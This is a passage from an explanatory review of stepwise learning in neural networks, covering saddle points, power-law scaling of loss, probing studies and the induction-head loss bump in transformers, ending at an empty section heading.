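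The theory also explains some temporary mistakes, such as predicting that a salmon can fly. Once fully learned, the shared mode and the animal mode each add 0.25 to this prediction and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5, which gives the correct answer of 0. In the example above, the prediction climbs to about 0.38 before it falls, because the network learns that salmon are animals before it learns much about how they differ from canaries. The total loss falls throughout. A network with one layer of weights never makes this kind of error, since each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right value. Children also sometimes hold beliefs that they can't have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones.

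Saxe and colleagues compared the model with children only qualitatively. They matched the order of learning, the alternation of slow and fast periods and the illusory beliefs, but did not fit the model to measurements of individual children. The model also seems to contradict a well-known finding that people learn and produce names fastest at a middle level, such as "bird". When trained on a simple family tree, it favours the broadest categories. Saxe and colleagues replied that naming experiments usually involve older people, and showed that the model favours the middle level if categories at that level contrast strongly enough. Since the theory can accommodate either order, a real test would need to measure the statistics of what children encounter and predict the order from them.

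The model does give "concept" an exact meaning, as a mode of the data, and a group of items has to stand out from the background to produce one. For a category of K items that share L features, among N items and M features in total, the 2018 paper defines its coherence as

coherence = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KL / √(NM)

where p is the probability that an item in the category has one of the category's features, and q is the probability of a feature elsewhere in the table. If the coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. A group of 40 items sharing 40 features, among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, has a coherence of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1, so the network can learn it.

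### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus occur near saddle points. A saddle point is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. The gradient is small near a saddle, so training slows down. In the tiny network with weights c and d, the point where both are zero is a saddle with loss ½s². From there, the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

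With two modes of strengths 4 and 1, training can come to rest only where each mode is either absent or complete, which gives four points:

| Modes learned | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | saddle |
| Weak only | 8 | saddle |
| Strong only | 0.5 | saddle |
| Both | 0 | minimum |

The training run in the earlier example starts near the saddle with neither mode, passes close to the saddle with only the strong mode, and ends at the minimum. The plateau just below a loss of 0.5 occurs as the run passes the second saddle. The run never comes near the saddle with only the weak mode, because the strong mode always grows first. Linear networks have many saddles, which can only delay training. As Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013, they have no poor local minima, where the loss rises in every direction and training could stop for good.

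In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that deep linear networks with very small starting weights follow this pattern in general, moving past a series of saddles and using more modes at each one. They proved a result about the passage between the first two saddles and supported the rest of the conjecture with numerical experiments.

They also found that where a wide network starts depends on the variance of its initial weights. With w units per layer, a variance well above 1/w puts the network close to a solution and far from any saddle, while a variance well below 1/w puts it close to a saddle and far from any solution. The usual random start described in the 2013 paper has a variance of exactly 1/w, which is on the boundary, so it is unclear whether the theory predicts long plateaus in ordinary training.

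### What the theory leaves out, and later extensions

A linear network can't learn nonlinear functions of its inputs, which excludes most of what makes neural networks useful. The exact solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate, and weights that start small, roughly balanced between the layers and free of prior knowledge. A network that has already learned something can behave very differently. If the data contain many modes, their loss drops may overlap and add up to a smooth curve. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, observe that exact theories of learning still depend largely on such strong assumptions.

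Zhang, Saxe and Latham give the most general extension so far in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025). A wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example when the weights of its spare units are zero. If the gradient is zero at some point in the narrow network, it is also zero at the matching point in the wide network, which is usually a saddle. Zhang and colleagues argue that training can move through a series of such points, adding one or a few working units at each drop in the loss. Depending on the network, a unit may be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across an image).

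In theory, units or modes should take off at different times for two reasons. In linear networks, the timing depends on the data, because stronger modes grow faster. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's input weights, including a simplified form of attention, it depends on chance differences in the starting weights. In the simplest equation of this type, a weight v grows at the rate v². If two such weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still only 0.083. The initial difference of about a tenth has then become a twelvefold difference.

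The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the simplified attention network. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, since the largest few of many random starting values tend to be close together. Widening a linear network had little effect on its plateaus. So a plateau in one kind of network can reflect the structure of the data, while a similar-looking plateau in another comes mostly from random differences between its units.

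The theory also predicts when steps should be absent. Large random starting weights generally prevent them. According to Zhang and colleagues, networks with tanh units, a common S-shaped type, probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. The tanh network in the 2013 simulations did track the linear formula, but those simulations used data with a strong hierarchy, so the agreement may not extend to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the training path covers only networks with two layers of weights, although they saw similar behaviour in simulations of deeper ones. They also leave open whether their list of resting points is complete. If it is, any plateau caused by one of these points would mean the network was temporarily computing something a narrower network could compute, which would make plateaus a useful diagnostic.

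In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied the first loss drop in deeper nonlinear networks by analyzing the directions in which ReLU networks leave the saddle at zero. In the best escape direction, a single mode dominates the deeper layers. The strongest mode in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer. This resembles the linear case, in which one mode grows before the rest.

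Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth units, including tanh. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the others start at ordinary size. The length of the plateau then depends on ε as follows:

| Layers with small weights | Plateau length proportional to |
|---|---|
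| 1 | a constant |
| 2 | log(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | 1/ε^(r−2) |

If two layers start with small weights, making those weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount. With three such layers, the plateau becomes ten times longer, and with four, a hundred times longer. The total number of layers affects only the constants in these relationships. In every case, the plateau is shorter when the inputs have a stronger linear correlation with the correct output.

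Rawal and DeWeese also found a case in which a drop doesn't correspond to one concept. They considered a network with a single number as its output and a target made up of several nonlinear features. Near the saddle, the network is almost linear and responds only to the overall correlation between input and output. The features therefore all begin to appear in its output together, in proportions fixed by the data, so several features contribute to the first drop. The result requires some linear correlation, so it doesn't cover tasks like the odd-or-even sums that Baherwani and colleagues used, in which no single input bit carries any information about the answer.

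For transformers, the closest counterpart to the linear theory is Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion's *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026). They generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The most recent group had the most influence and the most distant had the least. A small transformer with three attention heads learned the groups one at a time, from most to least influential. Its predictions first came close to those of a model that could see only the previous four tokens, then to those of one that could see eight, and finally to those of one that could see all twelve.

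All three heads first concentrated on the most influential group, and only later did one head move to the second group and another to the third. When the researchers set the starting attention weights to exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the network never got past the first group, because of the same kind of symmetry that stalled Saad and Solla's student network. Yüksel and colleagues proved that learning proceeds in stages for a simplified version of the task, but the results for the transformer itself are experimental.

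The number of stages depended on the data as well as the number of patterns to learn. With smaller training sets, the transformer completed fewer stages. When all three groups were equally influential, it learned one pattern first and then the other two together, so three patterns produced only two drops in the loss.

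## Smooth curves as the working assumption of deep learning, 2012 to 2021

While Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli were explaining steps in small linear networks, engineers were training much larger nonlinear ones to recognise photographs, transcribe speech and translate text. They watched training curves mainly to decide which runs were worth continuing, and they used tools designed on the assumption that a healthy curve improves quickly and then levels off. When they saw plateaus and sudden drops, they usually blamed the training procedure and looked for ways to speed up training.

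### Predicting a curve from its beginning

Engineers must choose a learning rate, a number of layers and many other settings before training a network, and they usually try many combinations. Klein, Falkner and colleagues wrote in 2017 that human experts "routinely inspect" learning curves to stop poor runs early. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter had already automated this in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their program regularly measures a network's accuracy on held-out examples and fits a weighted sum of 11 standard curve shapes, including the power law c − ax^(−α), where x is training time. The program allows only positive weights and rejects any curve that ends below its starting point, because Domhan and colleagues took it as known that well-behaved learning curves are "increasing saturating functions". After every 30 passes through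 the training data, it estimates the chance that the run will beat the best one so far, and stops the run if that chance is below 5 percent.

In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, early stopping cut the average search from 40 hours to 18. Some of the program's 11 curve shapes are S-shaped, so it can represent a slow start followed by a rise. However, a network on a plateau partway through training looks much like one that has finished, and the program would probably stop it. Searches with and without early stopping found about equally good networks, so late jumps can't have mattered much on these image tasks. But researchers who stop flat runs early will also see fewer late jumps than they would if they let the runs continue.

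### Steps in the curves of image classifiers

Some of the best-known training curves of the decade have obvious sudden drops. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which made it practical to train image classifiers with more than a hundred layers. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.1, divided it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and stopped at 64,000. The error falls abruptly at each cut, but they do not comment on the falls. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they treated a plateau in the error simply as a signal to cut the rate.

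Later researchers made even these steps predictable. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) describes the loss of a language model after s steps as

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

where the last term accounts for the extra drop that comes from lowering the learning rate. The formula accurately predicted whole loss curves for schedules that had played no part in the fit.

In a few sentences and a footnote, He and colleagues also mention a delay at the start of training, before any cut in the learning rate. At the usual rate of 0.1, a network with 110 layers took several passes through the data to get below 90 percent error, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes. They explained that this rate was "slightly too large to start converging". When they used a rate of 0.01 for about the first 400 steps, or roughly one pass through the data, the training error fell below 80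 percent, and they could then return to 0.1. The network reached similar accuracy either way. Their explanation is convincing because the data and the network were the same in both cases, so the plateau can't have been the time needed to discover a difficult concept.

### Saddle points and straight paths

Researchers who studied optimisation took plateaus more seriously. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that training stalls near saddle points rather than in the poor local minima that many people blamed. A simplified version of the argument assumes that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. All of them would then curve upwards, as a local minimum requires, about once in a thousand cases with 10 weights and once in 10³⁰ with 100. The paper's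 own argument uses the statistics of random functions, but it also implies that points with a high loss and zero gradient are almost always saddles.

Dauphin and colleagues, who included Ganguli, knew the theory of stepwise learning well. They cite Saad and Solla's symmetric plateau, and describe the curves of linear networks as plateaus followed by "abrupt transitions to better performance". But they wanted to shorten the plateaus. Near a saddle, gradient descent moves in the right direction, but very slowly where the loss surface is almost flat. For example, if the curvature in some direction is −0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.001, so it takes about 2,300 steps to get ten times further away. Their method, called saddle-free Newton, divides the movement in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature. In this example the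 multiplier becomes 1.1, and the same increase in distance takes about 25 steps.

Dauphin and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on a network with seven hidden layers that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. Ordinary gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0. When they switched to the new method, the error fell rapidly and eventually reached 0.57, compared with a previous record of 0.69. A small network that predicts text one character at a time also stalled and then improved sharply after the switch. It settled where the loss curved downwards in fewer directions, as one would expect if it had left a saddle. However, they said only that it had "possibly" been near one. They did not examine whether the networks had acquired any new computation.

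Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. They recorded a network's weights before and after training and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

weights = (1 − α) × starting weights + α × final weights

Here α runs from 0 to 1. They did this for seven models and concluded that training could in principle descend "a single smooth slope with no barriers". There were small exceptions, such as a low barrier near the starting point of one image classifier. They also looked at the paths training actually took, and found no evidence that saddle points or local minima had slowed it. They suspected that training was slow for more ordinary reasons, such as noisy gradients and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others.

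A smooth slope between start and finish doesn't guarantee a smooth training curve, as their own simplest example shows. It is a linear network with two weights that has to output 1 when the input is 1, which makes it the tiny network of the previous section with a mode of strength 1. If the weights start out equal, gradient descent follows the straight line exactly. With the same time constant and starting value as before, it passes these points:

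| Value of each weight | Loss | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 4.6 |

The loss never rises, but the weights take almost half the total time to reach 0.25, and the loss falls by only about 12 percent in that time. The straight-line experiment can detect obstacles, but it does not measure how fast training moves. A network could therefore pass the test and still have a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

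The finding did not hold for larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed it for a small network that reads handwritten digits, then tested three larger image classifiers. In two of them, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line. In the third, a ResNet with 50 layers trained on ImageNet, 100 evenly spaced measurements showed no fall before the very end. Lines drawn from slightly later in training crossed loss barriers, in two networks when the line started only about 16 steps into a run of 62,560. Frankle concluded that the original result described an easy problem. But by then, measurements of the loss itself had given much stronger support to the expectation of smooth improvement.

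### Power laws make smoothness a forecast

In many experiments, the loss follows a formula known as a power law with a floor:

L = E + A x^(−a)

Here x can be the amount of training data, the size of the network, the amount of computation or the number of training steps. E is the level that the loss approaches as x grows, A sets the scale, and a determines how quickly the gap between L and E shrinks. If a is 0.1, each doubling of x removes about 7 percent of that gap. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the gap follows a straight line.

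Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested this form in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of a data set, each about twice as large as the one before. In all four areas, the reducible error followed power laws with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, so doubling the data removed 5 to 22 percent of it. Earlier theories had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. For two fixed-size networks that translated German into English, the formula matched the measured errors to within 0.6 percent.

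In the same work, Hestness and colleagues warn in a footnote that these curves, in which each point is a separately trained network, differ from training curves. For the translation curves, they trained several networks with different seeds and used the median of the lowest errors reached, which would hide differences between runs. In their survey of earlier theory, they cite Seung and colleagues and Schwarze and Hertz in support of power laws, although both works also describe discontinuous drops as data grows. They also suggest that predictable curves could help engineers debug models, but an engineer who uses the curves this way will tend to treat a departure from them as a fault.

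Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the formula to the course of training. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI, most of them for 250,000 steps, and fitted their test losses with

loss = (a term that depends only on model size) + (2,100/S)^0.76

where S is the number of steps, adjusted for the size of the batches. The second term adds about 1.76 to the loss after 1,000 steps, 0.31 after 10,000 and 0.05 after 100,000. Its constants are roughly the same for every model size, so Kaplan and colleagues could use the early part of a curve to estimate the loss after much longer training. This is the same kind of extrapolation that Domhan and colleagues had made, but with one simple formula in place of 11 shapes. It applies only after what Kaplan and colleagues call "an initial transient period", so it makes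 no claim about the start of training.

Forecasts of this kind soon became part of planning large runs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the final losses of smaller models, some trained with only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a collection of computer code, and the prediction was highly accurate. Such a forecast could be accurate even if the loss fell unevenly during training.

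The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the power law a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges of x. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports such a change within single training runs. A language model's loss falls quickly at first, then abruptly starts to fall more slowly, so the curve on logarithmic axes is made of straight segments with a bend between them. In larger models, the bend comes at a lower loss and the line after it is steeper. So even the trend in average loss can change suddenly, though here the change is a slowdown rather than a drop.

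The formula also describes only the average loss, which Kaplan and colleagues computed over passages of 1,024 tokens. These passages mix common words, rare names, grammar, numbers and repeated phrases. A good fit makes large jumps in the average unlikely, but it gives little information about sudden gains on a few tokens, which barely change the average. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) later attributed the power law mainly to a model learning different tokens at different times.

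### Early studies of when networks learn what

A few researchers were already measuring more than the average loss. In 2019 Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA*, called a single loss value "the most common viewport" on training and proposed a more detailed one, Loss Change Allocation. For every weight and every step, they multiplied the distance the weight moved by the slope of the loss in that direction. If one weight moves by 0.02 where the slope is −3, it contributes −0.06 to the change in loss. If another moves by 0.01 where the slope is +2, it contributes +0.02. Together they lower the loss by 0.04.

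In small image classifiers, barely more than half of the weights were helping to reduce the loss at any given step. Learning also came in small bursts, which often peaked at the same step in every layer. A smooth curve can therefore hide coordinated events inside a network. But the bursts lasted only a step or so, and their timing alone does not link them to any particular skill.

Other researchers measured specific kinds of knowledge at successive checkpoints, commonly by probing. They froze the network and trained a very small model, the probe, to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds with few or no weights of its own, the information was probably already in the network. Repeating the test at many checkpoints gives a curve for each kind of knowledge.

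Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, followed the training of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from random weights. The model learned to reconstruct and predict different parts of speech at different speeds. Its knowledge of language and of the world did not generally keep improving as training went on, and neither did its performance on other tasks. This is hard to guess from a loss curve that keeps falling.

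*Probing Across Time* (2021) applied a varied set of probes to RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, which the researchers trained from scratch to save checkpoints. In Chen and colleagues' summary, RoBERTa did well on most linguistic tests early in training, while more complex tasks took longer. They also describe a 2019 study by Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, in which an older type of language model first formed representations suited to classifying single words and only later began to use distant context. These studies established that networks learn some things before others. That order could arise from either gradual or sudden change, since even two slow, overlapping improvements can have a clear order.

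The most ambitious of these projects, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers probed its network for many human chess concepts and mapped when in training, and where in the network, each appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, also assessed how the program's opening play developed. The team concluded that the network acquires human chess knowledge as it trains, even though its training included no human games.

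Later writers cite this work as evidence of sudden learning. Chen and colleagues list it among observations of "phase changes" in how networks acquire concepts in strategy games. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* lists its concepts among those that form during sudden drops in loss. The probing results alone cannot support that stronger claim. A probe shows that the network contains information the probe can decode, while the loss depends on whether the network uses that information. A probe's accuracy could therefore rise sharply long before the loss visibly changes, or without any visible change at all.

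### How rare were sudden drops?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that abrupt changes "are rarely documented directly at the level of validation loss", meaning loss on held-out examples. This claim does not cover the sudden improvements that Dauphin and colleagues saw in training error, the late start of the 110-layer ResNet, or changes that only a probe can detect. It holds only if we also exclude drops that engineers cause, such as the steps in the ResNet curves, which appear in test error too. With those exclusions, it fits the work described here, in which held-out loss mostly follows a smooth curve.

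It is less clear whether such drops were rare or only rarely recorded. Engineers stopped runs that looked flat, the power-law fits left out the beginning of training, and averaging the loss hid changes that affected few tokens. Chen and colleagues found a drop in BERT's loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000 of runs planned to last a million steps. A researcher mainly interested in the final loss could easily have dismissed a drop in the first 3 percent of training as part of the start-up phase.

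*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* similarly says that researchers treated breakthroughs as "isolated curiosities" and considered most of training predictable. Saphra is an author of both works, so their accounts aren't independent, and both introduce research on changes that others had supposedly overlooked. The description fits researchers who used power laws better than it fits Dauphin and colleagues, who regarded plateaus and rapid escapes as a central difficulty of training deep networks.

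## Induction heads and a visible bump in the loss, 2022

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tracked the average loss of 34 ordinary transformer language models during training. In every model with more than one layer, the loss fell unusually fast for a short stretch early on. The researchers linked this drop to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated phrases. The models developed these heads during the same stretch.

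### How an induction head works

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the current token's query matches the keys of earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. The head then adds the result to the information stored at the current token, where later layers can use it.

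Suppose a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again. If each word is a single token, an induction head makes "Dursley" a likely continuation as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head puts nearly all of each token's weight on the token just before it. This adds a record of "Mrs" to the information stored at "Dursley".
2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its keys from these records and its query from the current token, "Mrs". The best match is at "Dursley", so most of the weight goes there.
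3. The induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

In general, after a sequence A B … A, the two heads together predict B. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this because its match scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, and nothing stored at "Dursley" yet indicates which word came before it.

The rule works for any A and B, so it is a reusable computation rather than a table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues used this property to define induction heads. They gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability.

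Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the description in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer models, he replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of the heads' contribution to the loss survived. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99 percent. A simple induction pattern preserved about 65 percent, or about 75 percent when it also matched pairs of tokens, so the simple description covers most but not all of what these induction heads did.

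### What changed during the bump

To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues used an in-context learning score:

score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

The in-context learning score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. The score is negative when the model predicts the later token better, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. Early in training, the gap between the two losses was less than 0.15. It then grew to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

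Most of this change happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For the large models, that was perhaps 1 or 2 percent into the run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a "bump", a stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or after. In the one-layer model, the score barely improved, no induction heads formed, and the curve had no bump.

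Changes on individual tokens fit this account. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in language modelling would not explain why the models got worse at tokens where copying gives the wrong answer.

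The training schedule is unlikely to have caused the bump. The learning rate in the small models was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the bump, but the one-layer model had no bump. Another setting was scheduled to change only after the bump, at about 5 billion tokens. The bump also appeared when the researchers trained small models on a different collection of text.

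### Testing whether induction heads were responsible

The changes happened together in many models, but Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that something else might have caused them all. For example, the models might have been learning a general ability to combine information across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The timing is also less certain for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

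To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. In this "smeared key" design, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = m × (key at j) + (1 − m) × (key at j − 1)

The network learns the mixing fraction m, which lies between 0 and 1. If m is small, the key at "Dursley" mostly describes "Mrs", so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the bump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The change makes induction heads easier to form, so these results are what one would expect if induction heads caused the bump. But the change could also help any other mechanism that uses neighbouring tokens.

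The strongest evidence came from removing individual heads, which the team did more than 50,000 times across models and checkpoints. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, perhaps because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for copying to improve predictions. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each token separately. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the result was harder to interpret because heads and MLPs can interact. The team did not run these tests on its full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

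For the large models, the argument relied partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the matching words of an English sentence as the text repeated it in French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. These results make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning the heads account for.

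The team had also worked out the mechanism of an induction head directly from the weights of a two-layer model, and argued that large models probably work similarly because their curves look so much like those of small ones. Taking all of this together, Olsson and colleagues graded their best evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it:

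| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

### Why it became the standard example

Olsson and colleagues called the abrupt improvement "surprising", since one might expect in-context learning to grow gradually "as most things in machine learning do". They were also puzzled that the in-context learning score ended up about the same in small and large models. Large models were better at predicting both of the tokens the score compares, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage. The researchers cited earlier reports of small networks that jumped from chance to perfect performance during training, and did not present sudden change itself as new.

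They did believe they were the first to give a mechanistic account of such a change in machine learning. Saad and Solla, and later Saxe and colleagues, had already explained sudden drops in detail, but in idealised networks that learned artificial tasks. The new work identified particular parts of models that had learned from real text. Researchers have often referred to induction heads since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses them as a case study in its discussions of features, circuits and learning over time.

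Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7 percent of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same passage. A copying rule that applies to almost a third of all tokens can visibly change the average loss, whereas Olsson and colleagues noted that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on it. Most new abilities are probably closer to arithmetic than to copying in how much they change the loss, so one shouldn't expect each of them to produce a visible bump.

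### Minimal models of the sudden change

The Anthropic experiments did not explain why induction heads form abruptly. Reddy (2024) addressed this with a much simpler task in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. A small network received eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then had to label a ninth item of the same kind as one of the eight. Reddy tested the network on new kinds of item with randomly assigned labels, so the network could only succeed by using the examples it had just received.

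The network first improved slowly, as it learned to choose one of the eight labels in the sequence instead of any of the 32. Its accuracy then jumped as two attention patterns appeared together. In the first layer, each token attended to the one before it, and in the second, the final item attended to the correct label. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, one for each pattern, and this simpler model reproduced the jump.

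A further simplification shows why the two patterns depend on each other. Let β be the strength of previous-token attention and α the strength of matching. For N item-label pairs,

y = α × e^β / (e^β + N)

lead = (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

The lead is the difference between the attention on the correct label and the attention on any one wrong label. With eight pairs, it takes these values:

| β | α | Lead |
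|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.98 |

Strengthening either pattern alone has little effect, but strengthening both puts almost all the attention on the correct label. Each pattern therefore grows slowly while both are weak, as do the two small weights multiplied together in Saxe and colleagues' theory. The effect is sharper here because attention weights depend exponentially on the match scores.

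In this task, the network also seems to need the small, gradual improvement that comes before the jump. As the network learned to choose among the eight labels, its final layers became better at reading labels from the attention output, which strengthened the gradient for the two attention patterns. When Reddy used only eight possible labels, all of which appeared in every sequence, this first strategy gained nothing. Only two of six runs then learned the full solution, and the others settled on a worse one.

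In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a similar task using a network with eight heads in the second layer. The network had to match a handwritten character to one of two labelled examples. It guessed between the two labels for a while, with 50 percent accuracy, then quickly reached 99.99 percent. Several induction heads formed, and their effects added up. The network reached about 98 percent accuracy with either the strongest head alone or the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested heads only by removing them one at a time could wrongly conclude that most were useless.

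The network didn't need this many heads. When the researchers trained it with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but the drop came later. They used such a network to find out which parts of the computation made the change abrupt. During training, they "clamped" some parts, forcing them to produce the right output from the start, and watched how the network learned the rest:

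| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then drop |
| Previous-token step | matching and copying | plateau, then a sharper drop |
| Previous-token step and matching | copying | smooth |
| Previous-token step and copying | matching | nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the drop results from three interdependent processes: recording the previous token, matching and copying. They also showed that more kinds of character in the data slowed matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network.

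These experiments show that each process can be learned smoothly when the others are already in place, but not that induction heads develop gradually in an ordinary run, where the heads' strength rose at about the same time as the loss fell.

### Predicting the plateau and the cliff

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated how long the plateau should last. Their networks read sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol depended on the one before it, with probabilities that differed between sequences. A network can make rough predictions by counting how often each symbol has appeared so far. It can do better with an induction head, which finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and counts which symbols came next.

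They reduced the transformer to eight main parameters, plus some that depend on position. It still went through a long plateau, where it only counted single symbols, followed by a sharp drop as it began to count pairs. Only two parameters mattered much for the change, the strength of previous-token attention, δ, and the strength of matching, β. Near the start of the plateau, they grow at constant rates:

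rate of change of β ≈ I × H / (3N)

rate of change of δ ≈ F / (3N)

N is the length of the sequence, H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and I and F are positive numbers that depend on the data. F is positive because a symbol is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little even before matching works. Slight regularities like this one lead the network towards an induction head. The loss barely changes while β and δ are small, but falls steeply once they are large enough for the attention weights to become selective.

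Gibson and colleagues tested this by altering the end of each sequence to remove the regularity behind F. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly. The theory also predicts that the plateau's length is roughly proportional to N/H, so doubling the sequence from 256 to 512 symbols should make the plateau about 1.8 times as long. This held in the reduced model and in a simplified transformer trained to predict only the final symbol. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts delay induction heads. However, the formula does not account for the more elaborate training algorithms and position encodings that many transformers use.

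When the training sequences came from a limited number of sets of probabilities, a network could memorise them instead of forming an induction head. Below about 94 sets, it usually memorised and never formed one. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random seed. With somewhat more sets, the network formed an induction head but later lost it as it memorised the data. Networks that memorised also went from using single symbols to using pairs, but they did so gradually. A network can therefore learn a new computation without a sudden drop in loss, even on a task where it learns another one suddenly.

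### Few-shot learning in larger models

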